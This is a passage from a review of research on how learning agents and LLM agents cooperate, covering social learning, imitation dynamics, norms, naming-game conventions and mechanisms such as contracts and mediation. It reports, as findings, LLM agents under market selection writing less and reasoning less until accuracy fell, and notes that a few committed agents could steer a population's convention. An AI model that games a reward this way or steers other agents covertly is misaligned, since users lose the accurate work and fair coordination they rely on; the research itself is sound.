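| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | +0.31 | 28.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | +0.11 | 27.7 |
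| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | +0.10 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | +0.02 | 7.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | +0.01 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 0.00 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0.00 | 0 |

Argon's score rose to 0.943, well above any other model's. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never posted to the board. Models that scored higher alone tended to post more, but posting was not enough. Fable agents mostly checked the board, found it empty, solved the problem alone and posted a summary afterwards.

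Argon seems to have gained the most because its agents planned before using up their tests. In one run, an agent asked the others to wait, and they tested complementary inputs only after seeing its first results. In a run with the same functions, Astra agents shared no results until they had used seven of their eight tests on each function, which left little to coordinate. These are single examples. Eichhorn and colleagues also ran every model at a low reasoning setting, so the ranking might change at other settings.

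The researchers then varied the number of tests and the number of shared functions for five models. Four of the models posted messages, and on average they posted more when their tasks overlapped, though the effect was statistically clear only for Astra and, at some test budgets, Sol. Agents discovered the overlap by comparing values. With 16 tests per function, Sol agents posted about the same number of messages before reading one from a peer, whether or not they shared functions. After reading one, they posted 31.8 messages per run with full overlap and 7.7 with none.

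Fewer tests made Terra and Fable post more, as studies of human social learning would predict. Sol and Astra posted most and gained most with 8 or 16 tests. With 32, their gains largely disappeared, and some agents decided that their own data were enough. With four, they needed one another's data most but gained little. They often asked for general advice and didn't realise that their tasks were the same.

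Some models communicated even without a board. Eichhorn and colleagues put a file with a fictitious agent's request for data in a shared folder that the instructions didn't mention. Sol and Astra wrote messages in every run with four or eight tests per function. Luna never replied, although 149 of its 150 agents came across the request. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to start a conversation.

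### Copying skill files

Agents could post to and read that board without penalty. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) studied what happens when learning from a peer uses up resources that an agent needs for its own work. In one test, ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with different average payoffs. Before choosing, an agent could look at a peer's last choice and payoff, but reasoning about whether to look, and at whom, used tokens from the same allowance as the choice itself.

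A simple algorithm earned about 0.26 more reward per round when it could observe peers than when it worked alone, so the peers' choices contained useful information. Three small language models didn't benefit from access to peers. Their reward per token fell by 30%, 42% and 52%, though only the largest fall, for GPT-OSS-20B, was statistically clear. In 93% of comparable cases, an option that a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied was better than any it had found itself, but the agents all settled on the same few options and stopped looking for better ones. Another model, Qwen3-14B, often ran out of tokens while deciding whom to observe, and completed a choice in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% when alone. Jha and colleagues reserved tokens for choosing in one test and forced agents to explore in another. Each change fixed the problem it targeted, but neither made agents with peers reliably better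 than agents without them.

In a second experiment, groups of five agents wrote and revised skill files, which are instructions that an agent reads before a task. Each agent could improve its own file or copy a peer's. GLM-5.3-Flash agents that could copy were 1.3 percentage points more accurate on average during learning than agents working alone, but the agents working alone had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS-120B agents used a third fewer tokens when they could copy, partly because a copied file didn't need a new evaluation. With both models, agents that could copy were not clearly more accurate than agents working alone that had used the same number of tokens.

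Copying also reduced the variety of ideas. After 49 rounds, the five files in a GPT-OSS group that could copy descended from an average of one early revision, compared with 4.8 when the agents worked alone. GLM groups that spread four observations over the whole period finished 2.4 points above groups that made all four in the first ten rounds, when peers had produced little worth copying.

The narrowing occurs because agents that can copy a skill prefer to let others search for it, as the observers in Goal Cycle let the experts take the penalties. Suppose a skill is worth 2 to any agent that has it, and finding it reduces that agent's reward by 1.5. An agent on its own gains 0.5 by searching. If it can copy the skill without this penalty, it gains 2 by waiting, provided that another agent searches. If all the agents wait, none of them finds the skill.

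### When lack of skill prevents cooperation

Agents can become more competent by learning from others, but whether this leads to cooperation depends on who benefits from the new skill. Suppose two inexperienced agents that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma succeed half the time, and each receives 4 when they succeed and 0 when they fail, which gives the game's average reward of 2 for mutual cooperation. If both learn from an expert how to succeed every time, each receives 4. Defecting against a cooperator still yields 3, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium and the game becomes the Stag Hunt from the opening section. Any success rate above 3/4 has the same effect, because the average reward for mutual cooperation then exceeds 3.

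If the skill instead doubles the benefit that a cooperator gives its partner, from 2 to 4, two cooperators again earn 4 each, but a defector facing a cooperator also receives the larger benefit and earns 5. Each agent still earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so selfish learners still end at (1, 1), however skilled they are.

Social learning is promising in Willis and colleagues' mushroom game, where the obstacle was discovery rather than incentives. An expert could have shown the selfish agents which kind of mushroom to eat, although none of these experiments tested that. Social learning is less promising in Cleanup, because agents that never clean also get more apples when others clean well. A newcomer can learn how to clean by watching an agent at the river, but if it copies the agent with the highest reward, it will stay in the field picking apples.

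## How copying and social norms spread cooperation or defection

Agents can copy other agents' skills and how those agents treat their partners. If they copy whoever earns the most, cooperation can disappear from a whole group. But copying can also spread cooperation, depending on which agents meet and what the copying agents pay attention to.

### Copying the highest earner

Suppose a share x of a large population always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the rest always defect, and agents meet at random. A cooperator then earns 2x on average and a defector earns 2x + 1, so defectors average 1 more whatever x is.

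Suppose that in each round, every agent compares its average reward with that of another agent chosen at random. If the other agent earns more, the first switches to its behaviour with probability κ times the difference. Because defectors earn more, only cooperators that compare themselves with defectors switch, so the share of cooperators, x, changes at the rate −κx(1 − x). This is the replicator equation from the opening section, with imitation in place of reproduction. With κ = 0.1, the share of cooperators falls from 90% to 10% in about 44 rounds, and the average reward, 1 + x, falls from 1.9 to 1.1.

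Agents that never observe others can change their behavior in the same way. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation for agents that learn from reward while being encouraged to explore. The probability that an agent chooses an action changes like the share of a type in a population, with an extra term for exploration that works like mutation. In the matrix used here, the probability of cooperating, x, settles where log(x/(1 − x)) = −1/η, with η the strength of exploration. At η = 0.5, exploration keeps agents cooperating 12% of the time, although defection still earns more.

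An experiment with people supports the model. In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior* (2015), van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing identified which participants tended to look at what most others were doing and which looked at who was earning most. They then grouped similar people together to face a social dilemma. The groups that looked at top earners cooperated considerably less.

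### Returning the benefit to cooperators

Cooperating in this matrix lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Copying successful agents therefore spreads cooperation only if an agent receives over 1 more from others when it cooperates than it would if it defected.

Clustering is one way to achieve this. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. A cooperator then earns 2r + 2(1 − r)x and a defector earns 1 + 2(1 − r)x. The cooperator earns more when r > 1/2. At r = 0.6, it earns 0.2 more however rare cooperators are, so imitation spreads cooperation.

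Clusters can form when agents keep the same neighbours. For example, agents might be arranged in a ring, each playing the agent on either side, with a block of cooperators next to a block of defectors. The table shows each agent's total reward from its two games, for the usual matrix and for one in which cooperation gives the partner 3 instead of 2.

| Position on the ring | Benefit of 2 | Benefit of 3 |
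|---|---|---|
| Cooperator between two cooperators | 4 | 6 |
| Cooperator at the boundary | 2 | 3 |
| Defector at the boundary | 4 | 5 |
| Defector between two defectors | 2 | 2 |

If each agent copies whichever of its two neighbours earned more, a block of cooperators grows when the benefit is 3. The defector at the boundary has a cooperating neighbour that earned 3 and a defecting neighbour that earned 2, so it starts to cooperate. The cooperator at the boundary has a cooperating neighbour that earned 6 and a defecting neighbour that earned 5, so it keeps cooperating. With a benefit of 2, both comparisons are ties and the boundary has no tendency to move.

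The copying rule matters as much as the ring. If agents copy a neighbour only when that neighbour earned more than they did, the block of cooperators can only shrink, because the defector at its boundary always earns 2 more than the cooperator beside it.

*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which people played on such rings. The people had sustained cooperation whenever the ratio of benefit to cost exceeded the number of neighbours, which matches the threshold of 2 in the example. Two older language models, told to act like humans, did not follow this pattern. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in every condition. GPT-4 cooperated most when it had few neighbours and the benefit was large, but it cooperated more with randomly changing partners than with fixed neighbours.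 A network by itself does little to sustain cooperation among agents that don't adjust to what their neighbours do and earn.

Partner choice produces clusters without a fixed network. Suppose agents leave any partner that defects, and an agent without a partner spends m rounds earning nothing before it finds another. A defector that always finds a cooperator earns 3 once every 1 + m rounds, while a cooperator in a lasting pair earns 2 per round. Defecting earns less when 3/(1 + m) < 2, so a one-round search is enough to make cooperation pay better. If the defector can find another cooperator immediately, it earns 3 every round, and losing partners doesn't deter it.

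Reputation can sustain cooperation even if no two agents meet twice. Suppose helping lowers the helper's reward by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2, and agents help anyone except those they know to have refused help to others. An agent that refuses keeps 1, but if the next potential helper knows about the refusal with probability q, the agent loses 2q on average. Helping is therefore better when q > 1/2.

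This arrangement is vulnerable because, as long as nobody defects, an agent that helps everybody earns as much as one that checks reputations, so unconditional helpers can spread by chance. If only a share d of the population checks, the condition becomes qd > 1/2. At q = 0.8, defectors can invade once fewer than 62.5% of agents check. Refusing to help a defector may also damage an agent's own reputation. More stable rules excuse agents for refusing to help known defectors. Such a rule is a norm, meaning a pattern of behaviour that a group maintains by approving or punishing its members.

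### Competition between groups

Copying between groups can favour cooperators. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, agents meet only members of their own group, and 90% of one group and 10% of the other cooperate. Cooperators earn 1 less than defectors in the same group, but most cooperators are in the group where both types earn more. Averaged over both groups, cooperators earn 1.64 and defectors 1.36, so agents that copy high earners from either group will tend to copy cooperators. With shares of 80% and 20%, the averages are reversed. Cooperators therefore benefit only if the groups differ greatly, and copying within each group reduces that difference.

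Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated this kind of imitation among 512 users of AI assistants. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies under instructions to serve either the group or the user, then turned them into code. In each generation, users played several games of 20 rounds in random groups. Each then looked at one other user and copied that user's choice of model and instruction with probability

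1/(1 + e^−(π_j − π_i)),

where π_i is the user's own total reward and π_j the other's, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is weak selection, since a user copies an equally successful peer half the time and the most successful possible peer only 73% of the time.

The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. A welfare of 0% is the lowest total reward the game allows, and 100% is the highest.

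| Game | Group size | Users serving the group | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Preventing a disaster | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that competition between groups protected cooperation in the small groups. If half of all users serve the group, one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of such users, whereas a group of 64 almost never does. But group size also changed the incentives. For each unit contributed to the public good, a contributor got back 0.5 in a group of four and only 0.03 in a group of 64, and so lost almost twice as much by cooperating in the large group. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

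Imitation has favored cooperation more in games between two agents, where a strategy can retaliate against the agent that defected. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models from several companies write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A simulation of 12 agents then repeatedly replaced a randomly chosen agent with a copy of a high earner until all 12 had the same attitude. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperation was the most common outcome for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and aggression never took over in more than 27% of runs.

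Mistakes weakened this result. When each move had a 10% chance of being flipped, aggression won more often in all 12 combinations. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the standard prompt, aggression won 2% of runs without mistakes and 24% with them. When eight of the 12 agents began as aggressive, it won 12% without mistakes and 60% with them.

### Copying a partner's helpfulness

An agent can also imitate its partner's behavior without looking at who earns most. In the prisoner's dilemma, if agent 1 cooperates with probability p₁ and agent 2 with probability p₂, agent 1 earns 1 + 2p₂ − p₁. If agent 2 raises p₂ by s for each unit increase in p₁, agent 1 gains by cooperating more when 2s > 1. A partner that matches more than half of any change therefore makes cooperation worthwhile for a selfish learner.

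In larger games, an agent first has to work out what counts as cooperation. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), reciprocating agents measured an action's helpfulness by estimating how much it raised or lowered another agent's expected return. Besides the game's reward, they got a reward for keeping their own helpfulness close to that of the agents they imitated, which were ordinary selfish learners.

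The selfish learners became more cooperative alongside the reciprocating agents, both in a two-player Coin Game and in five-player versions of Harvest and Cleanup. Imitation by the reciprocating agents changed the selfish learners' incentives, because a learner's behaviour now affected how others treated it. Two agents that only match each other have no reason to leave a low level of helpfulness, so the method also needs a selfish learner to discover cooperation by experimenting in search of reward.

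### Learning what the group punishes

Matching a partner's behavior is harder in a large group, where agents do many different things at once. A norm can give them a common standard. Agents can learn to punish whatever harms them, but a norm requires them all to punish the same things.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2023) designed agents that learn norms by observing punishments. Each agent could see every punishment in the group, but not the other agents' rewards or policies. It trained a classifier network on these events to predict whether the group would approve or disapprove of a given behaviour, and received an internal reward for punishing in line with that prediction. If several agents happened to punish the same behaviour, others learned to expect it and joined in, which gave everyone more examples to learn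 from.

Shared norms emerged in populations of these agents, and under some conditions these norms helped the group coordinate and reduced free-riding. The method is practical because sanctions are public, so an agent can learn what the group disapproves of by watching others get punished, without breaking the rule itself. Owners of different agents might also be more willing to publish sanctions than rewards. But the designers built in the motive to punish, so the experiments don't explain why selfish agents would accept a loss to enforce a norm.

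Agents also have to learn to enforce norms. Köster and colleagues at DeepMind studied how they do this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). Agents foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect long after eating, so agents had trouble connecting the harm with the berry. In some populations the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it was visibly marked, and others earned a reward for punishing marked agents. Punishment came soon after eating, and agents learned to avoid the poison better than they did without a taboo.

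The researchers then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. The rule had no direct benefit and obeying it meant giving up food, yet overall returns rose further. With two taboos, agents met more rule-breakers and got more practice at punishing them, so they learned to enforce the rules earlier. Because agents learned to obey only after others had learned to enforce, they also learned to avoid the poison earlier.

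A pointless rule helps agents only when enforcement is hard to learn, because it gives them practice at recognising and punishing violations. Agents that can already do both only lose food under such a rule. A language model can often understand a rule from one sentence, so it may not need the practice.

### Generations of language models

LLM agents can pass norms on as written advice. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether cooperation would build up this way in the donor game. Twelve copies of a model each started with 10 units. In every round, one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. No pair met twice. The donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. It could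 therefore tell whether a small gift had gone to a generous agent or a stingy one.

After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again, for ten generations. The models, all from 2024, diverged sharply over five runs each:

- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** became more generous on average, though two of its five runs failed to develop cooperation.
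- **Gemini 1.5 Flash** changed little overall. Several runs improved and then collapsed.
- **GPT-4o** became less generous in every run. One typical strategy from the first generation opened with a gift of 20%, and one from the tenth with 6%.

Whether Claude's runs succeeded seemed to depend on how generous the agents were at first. Average gifts in the first generation were 50%, 53% and 54% in the runs that succeeded, and 44% and 47% in those that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to locate it. One would expect such a threshold if agents give only to those that give.

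In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's average resources rose, GPT-4o's barely changed, and Gemini's fell substantially. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and wasted much of what they had, while Claude agents punished in 0.06%. The threat of punishment may have encouraged Claude agents to give, but results varied so much between runs that chance could also explain part of their gain.

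Selection may not fully explain Claude's improvement. In its best run, new agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's new agents wrote less generous ones. If a model tends to add generosity whenever it rewrites a strategy, cooperation will grow even if generous agents have no advantage.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test whether a change comes from selection or from rewriting alone. The researchers gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their instructions. New agents with rewritten copies of profitable agents' instructions replaced those that ran out of money. In a control population, the researchers removed and copied agents at random. Accuracy in the control rose from 38% to 67%, apparently through rewriting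 alone, although with ten runs the change was not statistically clear. The donor game had no such control.

The same experiment showed that copying successful agents can also spread flaws that did not contribute to their success. In a market that charged agents for each token they wrote and paid them for any answer, right or wrong, the average number of tokens fell from 309 to 160 and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The market did not penalise accuracy, but agents that wrote less also reasoned less. Similarly, a user who copies a profitable assistant also copies its other traits, including how it treats other agents.

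### Conventions without a leader

A convention is a shared habit, such as driving on the left, that agents keep because each benefits from doing what the others do. Punishment isn't needed to sustain it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a convention forms in the naming game. In each interaction, two of 24 agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five interactions, and nobody told them they belonged to a population.

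With all four models tested, the agents settled on a single letter, within about 15 interactions per agent for three of the models. Agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched and switched after a mismatch, so small local agreements grew until all the agents used the same letter.

Groups of agents settled on some letters much more often than others, even when single agents had no preference between them. Ashery and colleagues studied this with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and two letters, Q and M. An agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no bias, so testing agents one at a time would have missed the bias that emerged in groups. An agent that had failed first with M and then with Q chose M next 84.8% of the time, but one that had failed first with Q and then with M chose Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third interaction, agents chose M 56.3% of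 the time, and its lead grew with each further interaction.

Critics argued that the models might be reproducing published experiments from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points to a second experiment, which added agents that always used a different letter. Once there were enough of these agents, the whole population switched, so the agents were responding to one another rather than following a script towards a fixed letter. The share needed also differed from the published results a model would have been trained on. In experiments with people, a committed minority of 21–25% could overturn a convention, but with language models the share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

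Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, repeated the naming game with open-weight models. At first, every agent saw the list of names in the same order, and agents appeared to agree mainly because they shared a preference among the names. When each agent saw the list in its own order, seven of eight models still reached agreement, but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list for every agent from the start, so their conventions can't have come from the order of the names.

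Larger populations may have less freedom in what they agree on. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a study in which Flint and colleagues replaced the models with simulated agents, which chose between two words with probabilities measured from each model. Above a certain population size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word, so the outcome was determined by the model rather than worked out by the group.

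When different models mix, the stronger one tends to prevail. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found this in naming games across seven model families. Larger models stick more firmly to the majority view in their memory, so weaker models adapt to them. No name was better than any other, so this influence came from persistence rather than accuracy.

### When a norm locks in a bad outcome

A convention can survive after a better one becomes available. Suppose everyone in the naming game uses A, but matching on B would now earn 200 instead of 100, and a mismatch loses 50. If a share y of agents uses B, choosing B earns 200y − 50(1 − y) on average and choosing A earns 100(1 − y) − 50y, so B is better only when y > 3/8. An agent that switches alone loses 50 in every interaction, then switches back when it copies more successful agents. The population therefore stays with A unless more than 3/8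 of agents switch together.

Punishment can sustain a rule that benefits nobody. In a group of 12, suppose a harmless berry is worth 1 to whoever eats it, and each of the other 11 agents fines the eater 0.2, for a total of 2.2. If five agents stopped fining, the other six would still impose fines of 1.2, more than the berry is worth, so no single agent can end the rule by ignoring it. Agents like those of Vinitsky and colleagues, which get a reward for punishing whatever the group punishes, would enforce this rule as readily as a useful one. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) notes that in human societies, the sanctions that sustain cooperation also enforce food taboos and sometimes harmful practices. It describes a plan to judge agents' norms against explicit standards of fairness.

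Some exploration can help agents escape mutual defection. Geng and colleagues studied a prisoner's dilemma in which defection damages the environment, which lowers future rewards. When agents explored moderately and cared enough about the future, mutual defection was no longer stable and they could reach cooperation from any starting point. This works because cooperation brings higher rewards in the long run in that game, unlike in the single-round prisoner's dilemma.

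A committed minority can move a group to a worse convention just as easily as to a better one. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct, one committed agent in a population of 48 (2%) was enough to overturn the weaker convention. Anyone able to add a few committed agents to such a population could choose its convention.

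## Experiments that compare the mechanisms directly

Scores from separate papers can't be used to rank the mechanisms when the papers use different versions of a game. In Cleanup, for example, agents earned a return of 970 with a shared reward in Guo and colleagues' experiments, 1,939 with varied social preferences in McKee and colleagues', and 4,613 with reward sharing in Willis and colleagues', but the three versions had different rules and numbers of agents.

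Comparisons with a rival method depend on how well the researchers set that method up. Altmann and colleagues found that inequity aversion failed in the usual prisoner's dilemma with 3 subtracted from every reward, but they set the guilt parameter β to 0.05, the value that had worked well in Cleanup and Harvest. In their payoff table, each penalty applies only once, so guilt needs β above 1/3 to work, and their setting was too low. Yang and colleagues' finding that LIO did better than inequity aversion in Cleanup also depends on how well they tuned each method.

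The scale of the rewards matters too. *MEDIATE* (2024) describes earlier benchmarks in which MATE's tokens did better than LIO and gifts, but in Altmann and colleagues' four-agent Coin Game, LIO coped better than MATE once the rewards changed. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, LIO agents cooperated with the original payoffs but much less when the researchers rescaled them without changing the dilemma.

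Reinforcement-learning agents are also built differently for different mechanisms. A LIO agent has a network for setting incentives, which an agent that exchanges tokens doesn't need. Tewolde and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to define the same agent under a different mechanism. Experiments that keep the game and the agents as similar as possible therefore provide more useful evidence.

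### Rewards and messages in a negotiation

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. The pool held up to five of each, and each agent had its own hidden value, from 0 to 10, for each kind of item. The agents took turns proposing a split, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The number of turns was random, because with a known limit one agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that its partner had to accept.

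Self-interested agents received the value of their own items, while prosocial agents each received the pair's total. The researchers also varied which communication channels the agents had. The symbol channel let agents send non-binding strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start. The proposal channel let them see each other's proposals, which were binding. Without it, agents still made proposals, but their partners had to accept or refuse them unseen. The table shows the share of the best possible joint reward that agents earned, averaged over 20 training runs.

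| What the agents could exchange | Self-interested | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Symbols and proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Without a channel, changing the reward added 0.18. Adding symbols made almost no difference to self-interested agents and added only 0.04 for prosocial ones.

The second gain is small partly because the game leaves little room for improvement. A random whole number from 0 to 10 averages 5, and the higher of two averages about 6.8. If one agent simply takes everything, the pair therefore gets about 5/6.8, or 73%, of the best total. Self-interested agents with symbols scored close to this, and they did in fact keep proposing to take all the items. A prosocial agent can do much better without hearing anything. If it keeps only the items it values at 6 or more and leaves the rest to its partner, each item is worth an average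 of

(5/11) × 8 + (6/11) × 5 = 6.4,

or 93% of the best total. The prosocial agents without a channel had already reached 95%, and symbols supplied four fifths of what was left. A game with more valuable private information might show a much larger benefit.

The prosocial agents' symbols carried information. A classifier given the messages and the item pool could predict the second agent's hidden values 81% of the time, compared with 20% when given neither. It could predict the first agent's values only 26% of the time, so the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener. Self-interested agents mostly repeated a single symbol.

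Binding proposals raised the self-interested agents' score by 0.10 without any change to their rewards. Being able to commit therefore made communication useful to them, as it did with contracts. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated play could make the symbols useful too, since the agents had no memory of earlier games and couldn't punish a liar.

The prosocial reward also left agents open to exploitation. In another experiment, the researchers trained a self-interested agent with a community of ten others, one of them prosocial. When the self-interested agent moved first and could exchange proposals, it got 81% of its maximum reward from the prosocial partner if it couldn't identify its partners, and 96% if it could.

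### Tokens, gifts and messages

*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) compares gifts, MATE's acknowledgement tokens, and RIAL, in which agents learn messages the same way they learn actions. The agents were Q-learners that used a simulated quantum circuit instead of a neural network. Pairs of them played repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken, with 15 training runs for each method.

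In the prisoner's dilemma, the best version of MATE led to mutual cooperation in more than 87% of rounds. Versions in which agents worked out the value of the token themselves reached 73–83%. When gifts were deducted from the giver's reward, agents soon stopped giving and learned to defect. Agents with no mechanism also learned to defect. When gifts came from a separate budget instead, agents cooperated only for brief periods. RIAL did slightly better than no mechanism but didn't sustain cooperation.

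RIAL partly succeeded in Stag Hunt, where agents need to coordinate. In Chicken, pairs using RIAL or paid gifts often settled into a pattern where one agent gave way and the other exploited it. Tokens again produced high rewards in both games.

Kölle and colleagues describe all these methods as communication, but a MATE token, unlike a RIAL message, also adds to the recipient's reward. The agents already observed both players' previous actions, so messages could add little information. The experiment is therefore better evidence for changing incentives than for exchanging information.

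The ranking of tokens, gifts and messages may also not apply to ordinary learning agents. In a separate test in Harvest, the quantum circuits did worse than a conventional neural network, and for long periods worse than random play. That test didn't compare the mechanisms, so the ranking comes only from the three small games.

### Four mechanisms for language models

Language models make comparisons easier because the same model can read the rules of any mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark, CoopEval, tested six models in four dilemmas, with every combination of models playing three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points, as in the single-round games described earlier.

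Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other, which drives both prices down to $2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

The researchers added one of four mechanisms to each game:

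- Repetition kept the same players together. Another round followed with probability 0.8, and players could see the last three rounds.
- Reputation changed the partners every round. Players saw a new partner's recent record, and in one version also the records of those the partner had played.
- Mediation let players hand their choice to a mediator whose full plan they knew in advance.
- Contracts let them agree on payments that depended on their actions.

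For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a plan, and the agents chose one by each voting for all the plans they approved of. A contract took effect only if every agent then accepted it.

To see how mediation works, suppose the mediator in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both agents if both delegate, but defects for an agent that delegates alone. Agent 1's rewards are:

| | Agent 2 delegates | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
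|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Agent 1 never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and it does better if agent 2 also delegates. Two selfish agents can therefore earn 2 each without any payment between them. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, though, because delegating alone also earns 1.

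Tewolde and colleagues proved a more general theorem. If some outcome gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism can sustain that outcome as an equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, this also requires a high enough probability of another round. For reputation, the full result requires players to know whom a partner was facing when it defected, so that they don't punish it for defecting against a defector. If players see only the partner's own record, the proof gives a weaker equilibrium that may rely on threats nobody would want to carry out. Under every mechanism, the theorem still allows universal defection, so experiments are needed to find out what the models will do.

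In the next table, 0 is the average reward when everybody defects and 1 is the reward when everybody cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
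| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts had the highest average, but the ranking depended on the game. Repetition did best in the trust game and nearly matched contracts in the prisoner's dilemma. Much of the lead for contracts came from the public goods game, where one defector among three players can undermine cooperation when the game is repeated.

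Part of the gap between 0.59 and 0.80 comes from free, reliable enforcement. The experiment enforced every accepted contract and supplied a mediator that always followed its plan, while repetition needed neither. Under contracts, a group could also succeed with one well-designed proposal, even if some members couldn't have written it. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts ensured that no player could gain by defecting, whatever the others did.

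A contract can raise the group's total payoff but divide it unequally. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 for full cooperation. These averages varied widely between repetitions, but they fit the researchers' observation that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts.

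Reputation did worst, perhaps because the models didn't reliably reward good records. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had just defected. The longer record, which should have helped them distinguish justified punishment from selfishness, scored slightly lower than the shorter one, but the difference was no larger than the uncertainty in the two averages.

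Tewolde and colleagues then used replicator dynamics to simulate users gradually switching to the models that earned them the most. Without a mechanism, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. It rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, and to 1.00 after rounding with mediation and with contracts. The method couldn't handle reputation. Copying successful agents therefore spreads cooperation once a mechanism makes cooperation advantageous.

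The rise to nearly 1 came from replacing weaker models, since no model learned during the simulation. Under mediation, for example, GPT-4o initially scored 0.24 and the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash about 0.86. The simulation also didn't allow new models designed to exploit the others. The models date from May 2024 to late 2025, so newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra may handle these mechanisms better.

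### When helping costs nothing

More capable models aren't always more cooperative. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, o3 did worse than the weaker o3-mini, even though the agents had no conflict of interest. Ten copies of one model shared a pool of 100 pieces of information, and each task needed four of them. A public list showed which agents held each piece. An agent that sent a piece kept its own copy, so it gave up nothing.

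To separate unwillingness from inability, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them. In another, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for what they needed and submit finished tasks.

The researchers also tried two remedies. One was a protocol instructing agents to request everything they needed, send information to whoever asked for it and submit tasks immediately. The other was a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, paid to the sender for each piece of information it shared. In the table below, the first three numeric columns give the number of completed tasks as a percentage of perfect play, and the last two give the change from the normal result.

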